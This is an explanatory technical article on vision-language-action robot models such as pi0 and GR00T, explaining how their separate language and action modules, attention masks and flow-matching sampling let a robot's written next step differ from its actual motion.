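# How separate language and action modules let a robot model's text and motion diverge

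## Robot models that produce both text and motion

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a program that controls a robot. Developers build it from a vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text. A VLA takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in ordinary language. It outputs motion, and some designs also output text, such as a short statement of the next step. In many recent VLAs, different parts of the network produce the text and the motion, and the two may not match. For example, the text may name one object while the arm moves to another.

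*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) named this young category of models. By November 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) had 89 works to review. The models they cover range from small ones for a single consumer graphics card to proprietary systems that clean homes not included in their training data.

### From a picture and a sentence to an output

Take a robot arm at a table with one cup on the left and one on the right. A person types "clear the table".

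A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or word fragments, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The instruction "Clear the table" is a handful of tokens. A vision encoder divides the camera image into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each patch. A small network called the projector then converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words, so the model receives the patches that show the two cups and the words of the instruction in one sequence. *OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source VLA of that name, describes this layout as the usual one. Roboticists often use "token" for any item in that sequence, whether it is a word, an image patch or a motor command.

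The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers in which each slot gathers information from other slots through attention. For each slot, a layer computes how much weight to give every other slot it can access, then mixes their contents in those proportions. If the instruction were "pick up the left cup", the slot for "cup" could receive information from the word "left" and from the patches on the left side of the image. After many layers, each slot holds a long list of numbers, called activations, that reflect both the scene and the instruction. In a VLA, this pretrained network is called the backbone.

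The model produces text through its language head, a final layer that turns the backbone's activations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again to get the next, so writing "pick up the left cup" takes one run per token.

To move, a robot needs precise numbers, such as joint angles, many times a second. Most recent manipulation models predict these numbers in action chunks, which are short sequences of future commands predicted together. In π0 (also written pi-0), a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, a chunk holds 50 commands. Each command has 18 numbers, enough for two arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso lift, with zeros for any parts the robot lacks (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0*, 2024). At 50 commands a second, one second of reaching toward a cup can thus take 900 numbers.

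### Motion in the same stream as text

The first vision-language-action models (VLAs) had no separate module for motion. Their language head produced movements as tokens, the same way it produced words. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each dimension of movement into 256 equal bins and assigned a token to each bin. Each small arm movement became a string of eight integers: a flag for ending the episode, three numbers for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. One of their two backbone models already had a token for every integer up to 1,000. In the other, they overwrote the 256 least frequent tokens, and OpenVLA later did the same with Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

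A robot model that uses a shared output head for text and actions does not necessarily produce text while it moves. Brohan and colleagues restrict RT-2 to valid action tokens when the prompt asks for a robot action, so it ordinarily outputs motion without text. OpenVLA's training loss covers only action tokens.

One variant of RT-2 produces both text and motion. Brohan and colleagues fine-tuned it for a few hundred steps on data in which a plan in words precedes the integers that encode the motion. For the instruction "I'm hungry", the plan reads "pick rxbar chocolate", and eight integers follow. The backbone attends to the plan while it produces the integers, which ties the motion closely to the text but does not guarantee that they match. The model can still produce "Pick up the left cup" followed by integers that move the hand to the right; only training on matching pairs makes this unlikely.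 Brohan and colleagues describe the variant's behaviour qualitatively and do not report how often plan and movement matched.

### Why developers moved motion out of the language head

The main complaint about RT-2 and OpenVLA was that they were slow. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three actions a second, each a single small movement. The 5-billion-parameter version produced about five a second, and OpenVLA produced about six on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card.

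Predicting a whole chunk this way multiplies the number of tokens. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-armed shirt-folding robot that needs 14 numbers per command and 50 commands a second, so one second of motion takes 700 tokens. Such sequences are also hard to learn from because neighbouring commands are nearly identical. In a toy version of the problem, the trained model ended up copying the first action. Pertsch and colleagues therefore compressed the chunk into a shorter code, called FAST tokens, which reduced the shirt-folding chunk from 700 tokens to 53. Later models also use FAST tokens as a training signal for the backbone.

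Compression made chunks learnable, but decoding them remained slow. π0-FAST, the version of π0 that outputs motion as FAST tokens, takes about 750 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 to produce one second of movement, while the original π0 takes about 100. π0-FAST is slower because it decodes 30 to 60 tokens one after another, each through a language model with 2 billion parameters. π0 processes the images and the instruction once, then runs ten refinement steps through an action expert, a separate set of transformer weights for motion with 300 million parameters.

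*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the same gap as control rates, 1.3 Hz for token-by-token models and 10 Hz for π0. These rates are how often the robot can get a new chunk of commands. Within a chunk, commands still reach the motors at up to 50 Hz. If someone nudges the left cup just after π0-FAST has taken in its camera images, the chunk that arrives three-quarters of a second later will still be aimed at the cup's old position.

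How much this hurts performance depends on the task. Pertsch and colleagues saw no loss of performance on tasks where only the robot moves, although the trials took much longer. Driess and colleagues found that π0-FAST took twice as long as their own model to clear a table, and that it often failed to open a drawer precisely enough in another task. They also object to discrete tokens because they limit how fine a movement the model can express.

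The speed gap has since narrowed. *FASTer* (2025) presents a model that still represents motion as tokens but produces several each time the network runs. On an RTX 5090, in the simulated benchmark LIBERO, it takes 112 milliseconds, compared with 176 for π0 and 197 to 556 for π0-FAST. For a robot with 21 degrees of freedom, the new model and π0 both take around 230 milliseconds, while π0-FAST takes 1,100 to 3,000. Speed explains why developers built separate motion modules, but it is a weaker reason to keep them than it was in early 2025. Developers have kept them anyway, and Kadam and Parsa call an action expert that uses flow matching, a method for generating continuous values from noise, the current default in frontier systems.

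In the table scene, the language head turns backbone activations into "pick up the left cup", while the separate action module turns backbone activations into 50 motor commands. The motor commands no longer pass through the language head, and nothing checks them against the sentence, so the motion can differ from the text.

### Instruction, text and motion

The instruction, the text output and the robot's motion form three pairs, and evidence about one pair is easily mistaken for evidence about another. Language following is how often the motion pursues the instruction. Instruction-to-text accuracy measures whether the text fits the instruction and the scene. Text-motion agreement is how often the text and the motion correspond to the same next behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

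The two cups are enough to break each of these alone, and also in pairs.

| Instruction | Text output | Motion | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear the table" | "Pick up the left cup" | Reaches for the right cup | Text-motion agreement only |
| "Pick up the left cup" | "Pick up a cup" | Reaches for the right cup | Language following only |
| "Clear only the left cup" | "Pick up the left cup, then the right cup" | Reaches for the left cup | Instruction-to-text accuracy only |
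| "Pick up the left cup" | "Pick up the left cup" | Reaches for the right cup | Language following and text-motion agreement |
| "Pick up the left cup" | "Pick up the right cup" | Reaches for the right cup | Language following and instruction-to-text accuracy |
| "Pick up the left cup" | "Pick up the right cup" | Reaches for the left cup | Instruction-to-text accuracy and text-motion agreement |

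A mismatch between any two of the instruction, text and motion can occur alone only if either cup would satisfy the instruction, the text names no particular cup, or the text describes steps beyond the current movement. When the instruction and text each name a single cup for the next step, one mismatch implies another. For example, if the text matches the instruction and the motion matches the text, the motion must also match the instruction.

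Suppose a robot is told to "clear the table," and its text names one cup as the next to pick up while its arm reaches for another. Both cups have to be removed, so the text counts as a sensible next step and the motion counts as following the instruction. Testers can detect the mismatch only by comparing the two outputs directly.

Most published measurements concern language following. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) measures it as how often the robot selects the object named in the command, and separately counts whether the robot then puts the object in the right place. For example, a robot told to move the left cup has followed the instruction if it picks up that cup, even if it then drops the cup and fails the task.

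Robot models often fail to follow language instructions. Driess and colleagues show π0 grasping a piece of trash after being told to put a spoon in the bin. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) to pick up a green mug and then asked for a pink one. It picked up the green mug in 90% of trials. The test was severe because the training instruction for this task named only the green mug, but a backbone that could tell pink from green before training should have helped more than it did.

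A robot can sometimes complete a task without following its instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that when a generic command such as "do something" replaces every instruction in LIBERO, π0 still completes 26.25% of the tasks and its successor π0.5 completes 46.9%. The image alone is often enough to infer the task. In the group of tasks that share one scene and differ only in their goal, the rates fall to 2.2% and 10.8%. A robot that clears the left cup on request may therefore be responding to the layout of the table and hardly at all to the word "left".

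None of these results involves the text output, so none measures whether the text and motion agree. Dalal and colleagues treat disagreement between the two as a separate fault. They say that, for the same camera image, the part of the model that produces motion may predict a movement to the right while the language head predicts "left".

### Which models still write text

Text-motion agreement only makes sense for a model that has a text output in use, and several well-known VLAs do not.

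Driess and colleagues note that Physical Intelligence trained π0 only on robot data. The language in that data describes what the robot is doing, down to labels for segments of about two seconds, and the training loss measures only errors in the motion. When π0 clears a table in stages, a person or a separate vision-language model supplies the command for each stage, such as "pick up the napkin". An observer who reads those commands on a screen is therefore reading π0's input, and if the arm does something else, π0 has failed to follow language.

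With π0.5, the robot model itself began to output text. Given "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert then generates motion using that subtask as its instruction. The same language head answers questions about images because the training mixture still included web data. π0.6 keeps this design, with a larger backbone and an action expert of 860 million parameters. According to *π\*0.6* (2025), the model predicts subtasks less often than it generates motion, so each subtask has to cover several action chunks and can go out of date while the arm is moving.

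*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents the next model in the family as "steerable". Kadam and Parsa note that it also takes subgoal images, which a small additional model generates to show what the scene should look like later. A log of the model's text would not include these images, which help guide the motion.

GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, uses its vision-language model mainly as an encoder. *GR00T N1* (2025) describes this component as a reasoning module, "System 2", which runs at 10 Hz beside a motion module that runs at 120 Hz. The word "reasoning" can mislead, because the component sends the motion module activations from its twelfth layer, well before any language head, and produces no text for a person to read. Robot training scores only actions.

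### What a reader of the text relies on

Kadam and Parsa group subtask text with the outputs that make a model's decisions explicit. People have practical reasons to use it that way, because it gives them notice before the robot moves. Someone sharing the table reads "pick up the left cup" and reaches for the right one, while an operator with a stop button reads it and lets the arm continue. If the arm then swings to the right, they have relied on text that was a reasonable plan for clearing the table but was wrong about what the arm would do in the next second.

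Suppose a developer finds that a robot keeps taking the wrong cup, although the log shows the correct subtask every time. The log records only what the language head produced, so it doesn't establish that the model understood the instruction and merely moved badly. The action module may have made little use of the word "left", or may have followed the layout of the table as it did in the "do something" tests. To find the fault, the developer has to know which activations and which text the action module reads.

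## How the action module reads the language model

As a backbone processes a camera image and an instruction, it computes activations for every slot at every layer. The language head uses only the activations from the last layer. The action module in π0 and its successors reads from every layer, while the one in NVIDIA's GR00T models reads the output of a single layer.

### One transformer with two sets of weights

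π0's action expert runs beside the backbone, layer by layer. Black and colleagues describe the pair as a single transformer with two sets of weights. Image patches and words pass through the backbone's weights, which come from PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The robot's joint positions and the commands of the action chunk pass through the expert's weights, which have no pretraining. The commands start as random noise, which the expert refines into a movement.

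The two sets of weights meet only in attention. In each layer, every slot computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The better one slot's query matches another slot's key, the more of that other slot's value it receives:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q stands for the queries, K for the keys, V for the values and d for the length of a key, which is 256 numbers in π0. The expert's weights produce Q for the action slots, but K and V include rows produced by both the expert's weights and the backbone's. In the fifth layer, for example, the slot for the tenth motor command can compare its query with the backbone's keys from the same layer, such as those for the word "left" and for the patches that show the left cup.

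The expert can be narrower than the backbone because the two share only keys and values. It uses 1,024 numbers per slot, compared with the backbone's 2,048. Black and colleagues made it small because it has to run ten times for each chunk. The program stores the backbone's keys and values so the expert can reuse them in every run. On an RTX 4090 with three cameras, encoding the images takes 14 milliseconds, the backbone's pass takes 32, and the expert's ten passes take 27 in total. π0.5's expert is the same size as π0's, while π0.7's is the same size as π0.6's larger one. All four experts attend to the backbone's activations.

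Each backbone layer computes its keys and values from the activations that enter it, so the expert receives the result of one layer only at the next. If π0's backbone first separates the left cup from the right one in layer 15 of 18, the expert can use that distinction only in layers 16 to 18. The expert never receives what the backbone's last layer adds, although the language head can.

### Which slots can read which

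An attention mask sets which slots can read which others. π0's mask divides the slots into three blocks, and all the slots within a block can read each other.

| Slots that read | Images and instruction | Joint positions | Noisy commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | Yes | No | No |
| Joint positions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy commands | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the top row, Black and colleagues blocked the image and word slots from reading joint positions and noisy commands, to protect what the PaliGemma backbone had learned in pretraining. PaliGemma had never received these inputs, and reading them would have made the slots behave less predictably. The joint positions stay fixed while the commands change, so putting the positions in their own block lets the program store their keys and values too.

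Under this mask, information flows only from the backbone to the action expert. The backbone computes the same activations for the two cups whether the expert then generates a reach to the left or to the right. If the model writes "pick up the left cup", the sentence can be a plan or a prediction, but not a report of the commands the expert has just generated. The backbone receives evidence of the movement only from the next set of observations, after the arm has moved.

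In the top row, the backbone also doesn't receive the joint positions. π0's expert receives the exact values, but the backbone can only estimate them from the images, and any text it produced would rely on those estimates. According to Ai and colleagues, later models give the backbone the joint positions, π0.6 as text tokens and π0.7 through a linear projection.

From π0.5 onward, the training sequences also contain FAST tokens, which encode the same movement that the expert is learning to generate. Ai and colleagues show a mask that prevents the FAST tokens and the expert's commands from reading each other. Without it, the expert might learn to copy the FAST tokens in training and would then fail at run time, when they are absent. *π\*0.6* states that the model therefore predicts the discrete and continuous versions of a movement independently. Only shared activations and training examples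 keep the two versions alike. A sentence and a movement are more loosely related, since many movements fit "pick up the left cup".

### The sampled word and the stored activations

The language head chooses the next word from the final activations of the last slot in the sequence. The expert generates motion from the keys and values of all the slots, at every layer. The last text slot also uses those keys and values, but the backbone's weights produce its queries, while the expert's weights produce the action slots' queries. Text and motion therefore depend on the same shared state but can weight its parts differently. For example, the expert may give most weight to the image patches that show the nearer cup while the text slot gives most weight to the word "left".

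The text and the motion can differ even when the language head and the action expert both read the activations accurately. Suppose the instruction is "clear the table" and the activations slightly favour the left cup, so the language head gives "left" a probability of 55% and "right" 45%. The program samples a word from these probabilities and gets "right". This sampling happens outside the network and does not change the stored keys and values. An action expert that reads them does not receive the displayed word and may well send the arm to the left cup.

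The sampled word can influence the motion only if the program adds it to the context and runs it through the backbone, which gives the word keys and values of its own. π0.6 works this way with its subtask text. *π\*0.6* writes the log-probability of the model's full output as a sum of three terms:

log p(text | observation, instruction) + log p(FAST tokens | observation, instruction, text) + log p(motion | observation, instruction, text)

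The last term is conditioned on the text, so the motion can depend on it. But the term is also conditioned on the observation and the instruction, so the expert can still rely mostly on the images. It would be hard to score how well a finished movement matches the text, because flow-matching models do not readily give the probability of a particular movement. *π\*0.6* raises this difficulty to explain why some reinforcement learning methods suit these models badly.

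π0.7 separates the two outputs further. A person or a separate high-level policy supplies its subtask text. Ai and colleagues build that policy on the same architecture and fine-tune it from π0.7 on records of people coaching the robot step by step. The text then comes from one network and the motion from another, with no shared activations between them. Both networks receive observations of the same scene, but the policy's choice of a cup reaches the action expert only through the written subtask and any subgoal image generated from it. As with π0, the text on the screen is an input to the motion model.

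### A single layer in GR00T

GR00T N1's action module is a diffusion transformer, a separate network that alternates self-attention and cross-attention layers. In the self-attention layers, 16 noisy commands and the robot's joint state attend to each other. In the cross-attention layers, they attend to the backbone's output, which includes the words of the instruction and 64 image slots per camera frame. The module computes its own keys and values from that output, whereas π0's action expert reuses the ones the backbone computed for its own attention.

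All the cross-attention layers receive the same activations, from the backbone's 12th layer. *GR00T N1* reports that using a middle layer instead of the final one gave faster inference and a higher success rate. Inference is faster because the later layers don't have to run. The paper doesn't explain the higher success rate.

NVIDIA has replaced the backbone in every version since, and it has published less about the layer.

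| Version | Backbone | Layer that the action module reads |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Eagle-2 | 12 |
| N1.5 | A tuned version of Eagle 2.5 | 12, according to a third party |
| N1.6 | A variant of Cosmos-2B | Not stated |
| N1.7 | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 16 in one published configuration |

NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) describes a frozen backbone and a simpler connection between the vision encoder and the language model, but it gives no layer number. The figure of 12 comes from *GR00T N1.5 robocasa baseline*, a model card for a fine-tuned version. According to the card, this version has the same architecture as NVIDIA's release.

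NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) mentions that N1.5 also had a four-layer transformer adapter after the backbone, which N1.6 removes. In N1.5, then, any text from the backbone and the robot's movement would both have been computed from the 12th layer's activations, but the layers above the 12th could affect only the text, and the adapter could affect only the movement.

For N1.6, NVIDIA doubled the diffusion transformer from 16 layers to 32 and trained the top four layers of the backbone during pretraining. The error in the motion can train a backbone layer only if the action module reads the output of that layer or a later one. The module therefore probably reads from the top of whatever part of the backbone N1.6 runs, though that part may be a shortened network. NVIDIA's pages are inconsistent about which backbone N1.6 used. *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026), a model card for a fine-tuned N1.7,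 calls it Eagle.

NVIDIA (2026) describes N1.7 as an "open reasoning" model whose backbone handles task decomposition and multi-step reasoning. The ApplePnP card lists actions as the only type of output, so an operator cannot read that reasoning, as with N1.

The next model may not share this layout. GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has previewed GR00T N2, which has a new "world action model" architecture. NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?* calls the model GR00T 2 and traces it to the DreamZero research project.

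An action module that reads from a middle layer does not receive what the backbone computes in later layers. Suppose a developer runs all the layers of N1's backbone, attaches its language head and asks which cup the robot should take. If the later layers determine that "the one by the kettle" means the left cup, the text will be right, but the action module will have received activations from before that step. It may still select the left cup, because its own layers can combine the word "kettle" with the image patches, but it has to learn to do so from robot data. NVIDIA's higher success rate suggests that the later layers added little that the robot's tasks needed, but it does not show that text from those layers would match the motion.

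Neither company has published a controlled comparison of the two ways of reading. Black and colleagues built a 470-million-parameter baseline, π0-small, whose action expert reads the observation encoder's output through cross-attention, much as GR00T's does. But π0-small also lacks a pretrained vision-language backbone and encodes images and language differently from π0, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of the connection.

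### Tracing the instruction inside the action module

Experiments are needed to find out how much an action module uses of what its mask lets it read. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, traced the influence of the instruction through the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They used versions of both models fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They randomly sampled 10,000 of the roughly 101,000 time steps in 378 recorded demonstrations. For each sampled step, they gave the model two camera views, the robot's state and either the original instruction or a corrupted one.

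They corrupted the instructions in five ways:

- **Synonym:** a noun or verb gives way to a word with the same meaning.
- **More general word:** "apple" becomes "fruit", for example.
- **Reversed direction:** "the left plate" becomes "the right plate".
- **Absent object:** a noun gives way to one of 50 objects that appear in no LIBERO scene.
- **Empty instruction:** the model receives no words at all.

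To find where a corruption takes effect, they used activation patching. Take a step where the original instruction mentions the left plate and the corrupted one the right plate. The researchers run the model on the corrupted instruction, but at one layer of the action module they put back the activations from the original run. If the output changes a great deal, that layer carries information about the instruction that the motion depends on. Their measure of the output is the flow-matching error, which is the squared difference between the model's refinement of the noisy commands and the refinement that leads to the demonstrated movement:

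effect of a layer = error with the original activations put back − error without them

Each activation patching measurement takes another run of the model, so Wulff and Cangelosi began with attribution patching. This method estimates the effect of patching a layer by multiplying the change in its activations by the gradient of the error with respect to those activations. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect for all the layers. The researchers then checked selected layers with activation patching.

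Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in both models. These effects peaked in layer 1 of π0.5's expert, counting from 0, and in layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T N1.7's. π0.5 responded slightly more to changes in verbs than in nouns, while GR00T responded more to nouns. GR00T was more sensitive overall, and in its late layers the empty instruction had the strongest effect.

Naming an absent object in the instruction had little effect, though Wulff and Cangelosi had expected a large one because it makes the task impossible. In GR00T N1.7, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym or a more general word. In π0.5, it had less effect than changing the verb phrase. If someone tells the robot to pick up an umbrella when the table holds only cups, a language head might correctly answer that there is no umbrella while an action module this insensitive to the noun reaches for a cup.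 Wulff and Cangelosi did not measure text output, so they did not test for this mismatch, but their result makes it plausible.

### Where the words enter

Each action module receives the instruction differently. GR00T N1.7's diffusion transformer has 32 layers, half of them cross-attention, and a mask lets it read the instruction's words directly in only every fourth layer, eight in total. The estimated effects were concentrated in layers 0 to 10 and rose after each cross-attention layer, with an extra spike at layer 5, just after the second layer that reads words. The activations also shifted in a pattern that repeated every four layers.

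In π0.5, where every layer of the expert can read the instruction, the effects were strongest in the earliest layers, around layer 6, and past layer 12. Expert layer 1 reads keys and values from backbone layer 1, where the backbone has barely begun to process the sentence. If the instruction affects the motion mainly through the earliest layers, the motion depends on something close to the bare words, while the language head uses activations that have passed through the whole backbone. The robot's text and motion could then differ because one is based on a late version of the instruction and the other on an early version.

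That reading of π0.5 is tentative because attribution patching, which estimates the effects with less computation, worked poorly on this model. Its results correlated closely with those of activation patching for GR00T N1.7 (0.946), but no better than chance for π0.5 (0.089). The disagreement was worst for reversed directions, where attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any corruption and activation patching found a negative one. Leaving out that corruption raised the correlation only to 0.097. Wulff and Cangelosi maintain that the broad trend holds, since activation patching also found the early layers most affected. The signs of the effects are hard to interpret in any case, because a negative value has opposite meanings in the paper's formula and its discussion. The sizes and positions of the effects are more reliable than the signs, and more reliable for GR00T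 than for π0.5.

Wulff and Cangelosi call the link between these patterns and the two architectures a hypothesis, because the models differ in other ways besides how they read language, including their backbones and training. GR00T's repeating four-layer pattern follows its mask so closely that the mask is the most likely cause. The contrast between GR00T's early concentration and π0.5's wider spread has many more possible explanations.

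A large effect is also hard to interpret, because the error measure compares every prediction with the original demonstration, even after the instruction has changed. If "left plate" becomes "right plate" and the model correctly aims at the right plate, the error goes up. The strong reaction to reversed directions may therefore reflect good language following, poor language following or a mixture. Wulff and Cangelosi say their results show whether and where language influences the motion, but not whether the model interprets it correctly. The sample is also narrow despite its 10,000 steps, because LIBERO-10 has only ten tasks with short, formulaic instructions, and the reversal applies only to instructions that contain a direction.

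They also compared the overall similarity of activations in the original and corrupted runs. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the motion but left the overall pattern of activations nearly unchanged. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words such as "left" and "right" have very similar internal representations because they occur in similar contexts. A small difference in the shared state can then send the arm to the other side of the table. Another component that reads that state, such as a language head, may not be equally sensitive to the difference.

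### Information that the motion does not use

Other studies from 2026 test how much the motion depends on language. *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of five VLAs by Grant, Zhao and Wang that Wulff and Cangelosi discuss, found that fine-tuned models were effectively vision-only. When the instruction was empty, inserting activations from the image slots was enough to restore nearly identical behaviour. This fits the earlier finding that π0.5 completes almost half of LIBERO's tasks when the instruction is only "do something".

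That conclusion is less certain for models like π0, because their attention mask lets image slots and instruction slots read each other. After the first layer, the image slots may already contain information about the instruction. If the activations came from a run with a normal instruction, they could have carried some of that information with them. Wulff and Cangelosi reconcile the two studies differently, by noting that Grant and colleagues measured whether the robot's behavior stayed the same, whereas patching measures whether a change of wording alters the computation at all. The word "left" can change a model's internal computation even if the model can complete most tasks from the image alone.

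They also discuss *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering* by Miao, Kim and colleagues, who adjusted the activations of VLAs in directions associated with successful attempts. This led the models to use knowledge about the task that they held but did not act on by default. When a robot writes "pick up the left cup" but takes the right one, its activations might therefore have contained information about the correct cup that the language head used and the action module did not.

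## Generating motion by flow matching and diffusion

Even an action module that uses everything in the backbone's activations can move to different cups on different runs, because it starts each action chunk from fresh random noise. Flow matching trains the action experts of π0 and its successors to turn this noise into movement.

### From noise to a movement

Each training example pairs an observation with a demonstrated chunk of commands. The program draws noise of the same size as the chunk from a bell curve centred on zero. It also draws a time τ between 0 and 1, then mixes the noise and the demonstrated action:

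noisy point = τ × action + (1 − τ) × noise

At τ = 0 the point is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. The path between them is a straight line, so the velocity along it is constant:

velocity = action − noise

The expert receives the noisy point and the time, reads the backbone's keys and values, and estimates the velocity. Training reduces the squared error, averaged over many demonstrations, noise draws and times:

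loss = ‖estimated velocity − (action − noise)‖²

Suppose one number in a chunk has a demonstrated action of 0.6, with noise of −0.4 and a time of 0.25. The noisy point is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.15, and the target velocity is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0.

At run time there is no demonstrated action. The program starts with random noise, uses the expert to estimate a velocity, and adds one-tenth of that velocity to the current values. It does this ten times. If one number starts at −0.4 and the estimated velocity is 1.0 at every step, the number rises to −0.3, then −0.2, and reaches 0.6 after the tenth step. In practice the estimate changes from step to step, and all the numbers in the chunk are updated together.

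The π papers define the target velocity as noise minus action, while *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as action minus noise. In the π0 paper, Black and colleagues add the estimated velocity while moving from τ = 0 to τ = 1, which does not fit their printed target. A network trained on that target would estimate −1.0 in the example, and ten steps from −0.4 would end at −1.4. Flipping the sign of either the target or the update fixes the mismatch, so it is probably a notation error.

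Black and colleagues draw τ more often near 0, where the point is mostly noise and the expert mainly has to predict the average movement for the observation. They consider this harder than predicting an average image from a caption, because an observation narrows down the possible movements much more than a caption narrows down the possible images.

### How the noise picks a cup

Suppose −1 means reaching for the left cup, +1 means reaching for the right, and 60% of the demonstrations go left. Near τ = 0, the noisy point carries almost no information about which cup the demonstrator chose, so the best estimate points toward the average, −0.2. As τ grows, the points that lead to the two cups separate, and the estimate turns toward one of them. The starting noise determines which cup the robot reaches for in each run. A perfectly trained network would take starting values below about 0.25 to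 the left cup and the rest to the right. Noise drawn from a standard bell curve falls below 0.25 about 60% of the time, so the robot would choose each cup as often as the demonstrators did.

Diffusion heads work in much the same way. They learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise, often by predicting the noise, and some add fresh noise during sampling. Black and colleagues call flow matching a variant of diffusion. The names also overlap. For example, the action expert in *VLAFlow* (2026) is a "diffusion transformer" that predicts a flow-matching velocity.

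A regression head trains on squared error and outputs one movement directly, without using noise at run time. *A1* (2026) offers its model with either this kind of head or a flow-matching expert. If 60% of demonstrations are at −1 and 40% at +1, the regression output with the lowest squared error is their average, −0.2, a reach into the gap between the cups. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure on a surgical robot whose demonstrations showed two ways to grasp a piece of tissue. The regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy, which had settled on one grasp, succeeded 85% of the time, so a robot does not need to reproduce every option to do the task.

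Such two-way choices seem to be rare in standard tests. Pan and colleagues compared flow matching with regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both, and included a version of π0 fine-tuned on LIBERO. The two methods performed about equally on most tasks, and flow matching was clearly better only on a few that need high precision. They also sampled many movements from deliberately ambiguous states. In one, the robot could go around a T-shaped block on either side, but every sampled movement went to the same side. Starting flow matching from zero instead of random noise left success unchanged on two of three tasks and lowered it from 80% to 78% on the third. Pan and colleagues attribute flow matching's advantage to repeated refinement combined with noise during training.

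Datres and colleagues estimated that the demonstrations contain 1.01 to 1.03 distinct options for a typical state in LIBERO and up to 2.27 in the tissue task. They leave open whether large collections of real robot data resemble the benchmarks. A robot could therefore go left in 60% of runs from the same state, but the benchmark results suggest that many trained robots would go to the same cup nearly every time.

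### How often two separate draws agree

The program samples the text from the language head's probabilities, while the action expert's movement depends on a different random draw. If the sampled text never enters the expert's input, the two draws are independent given the shared activations, and the chance that they match is a sum over the options:

P(agreement) = Σ p_text(option) × p_motion(option)

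Suppose the instruction is "clear the table", the text names the left cup with probability 0.7 and the motion goes left with probability 0.6.

| | Motion goes left (0.6) | Motion goes right (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Text names left (0.7) | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Text names right (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The outputs agree in 0.42 + 0.12 = 54% of runs. Even if both outputs had identical probabilities, with 0.7 for the left cup, they would agree in only 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of runs. A mismatch in one run is therefore weak evidence that either part of the model misread the scene.

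If the program always picks the most likely word and starts the motion from fixed noise, the text and the motion will either always match or never match in a given scene. The same is true if a regression head produces the motion and the text is chosen this way. If only the motion is fixed and it always goes left, the probability of agreement equals the probability that the text names the left cup, which is 70% here.

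High agreement across many scenes can hide this independence. Suppose that in nine scenes out of ten only one cup is within reach, so both outputs always select it, and the tenth is the table scene above. Average agreement is then 95.4%, although neither output influences the other. Only scenes with several reasonable options can show whether the text affects the motion.

If the expert receives the sampled text, the second factor becomes a conditional probability:

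P(agreement) = Σ p_text(option) × p_motion(option, given text that names it)

If the expert goes to the named cup in 95% of runs, whichever cup that is, agreement is 95%. If it goes left in 90% of runs when the text names the left cup, but goes right in only half of runs when the text names the right cup, agreement is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. If its motion doesn't depend on the text, agreement falls back to 54%. π0.5 does condition its motion on its text. In the formula that Black and colleagues give for its policy, the motion depends on the subtask text but not on the original instruction.

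The models in *VLAFlow* generate no language when they run, so they have no text-motion agreement to measure. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) presents a model whose backbone reads the current noisy action during refinement, so the backbone's activations depend on that action. π0's attention mask prevents this. Text computed from those activations could in principle reflect the motion, but only if the program generates the text during or after refinement.

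### A second prediction of the motion

Models trained with knowledge insulation learn to predict each movement twice, as FAST tokens from the language head and as continuous commands from the action expert. (The recipe also uses a stop-gradient, which keeps the expert's training signal out of the backbone.) π0.5 learns both predictions in its second training stage, with a combined loss:

loss = token error + α × flow-matching error

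The token error covers both ordinary words and FAST tokens. Black and colleagues set α to 10. The attention mask keeps the two predictions independent.

The robot normally moves without producing any FAST tokens. A developer could still decode them at run time to get a readable prediction of where the arm is about to go. But this would be a separate prediction, because the tokens would not depend on the noise that determined the expert's choice, and the expert would not receive them. Even if both predictors matched the demonstrators perfectly and chose the left cup with probability 0.6, their sampled movements would go to the same cup in only 52% of runs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

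A flow-matching expert does not readily give a probability for its chunk, and the tokens' probability does not measure the robot's confidence in its movement. The language head assigns that probability to its own version of the movement, so it can be high while the expert sends the arm to the other cup.

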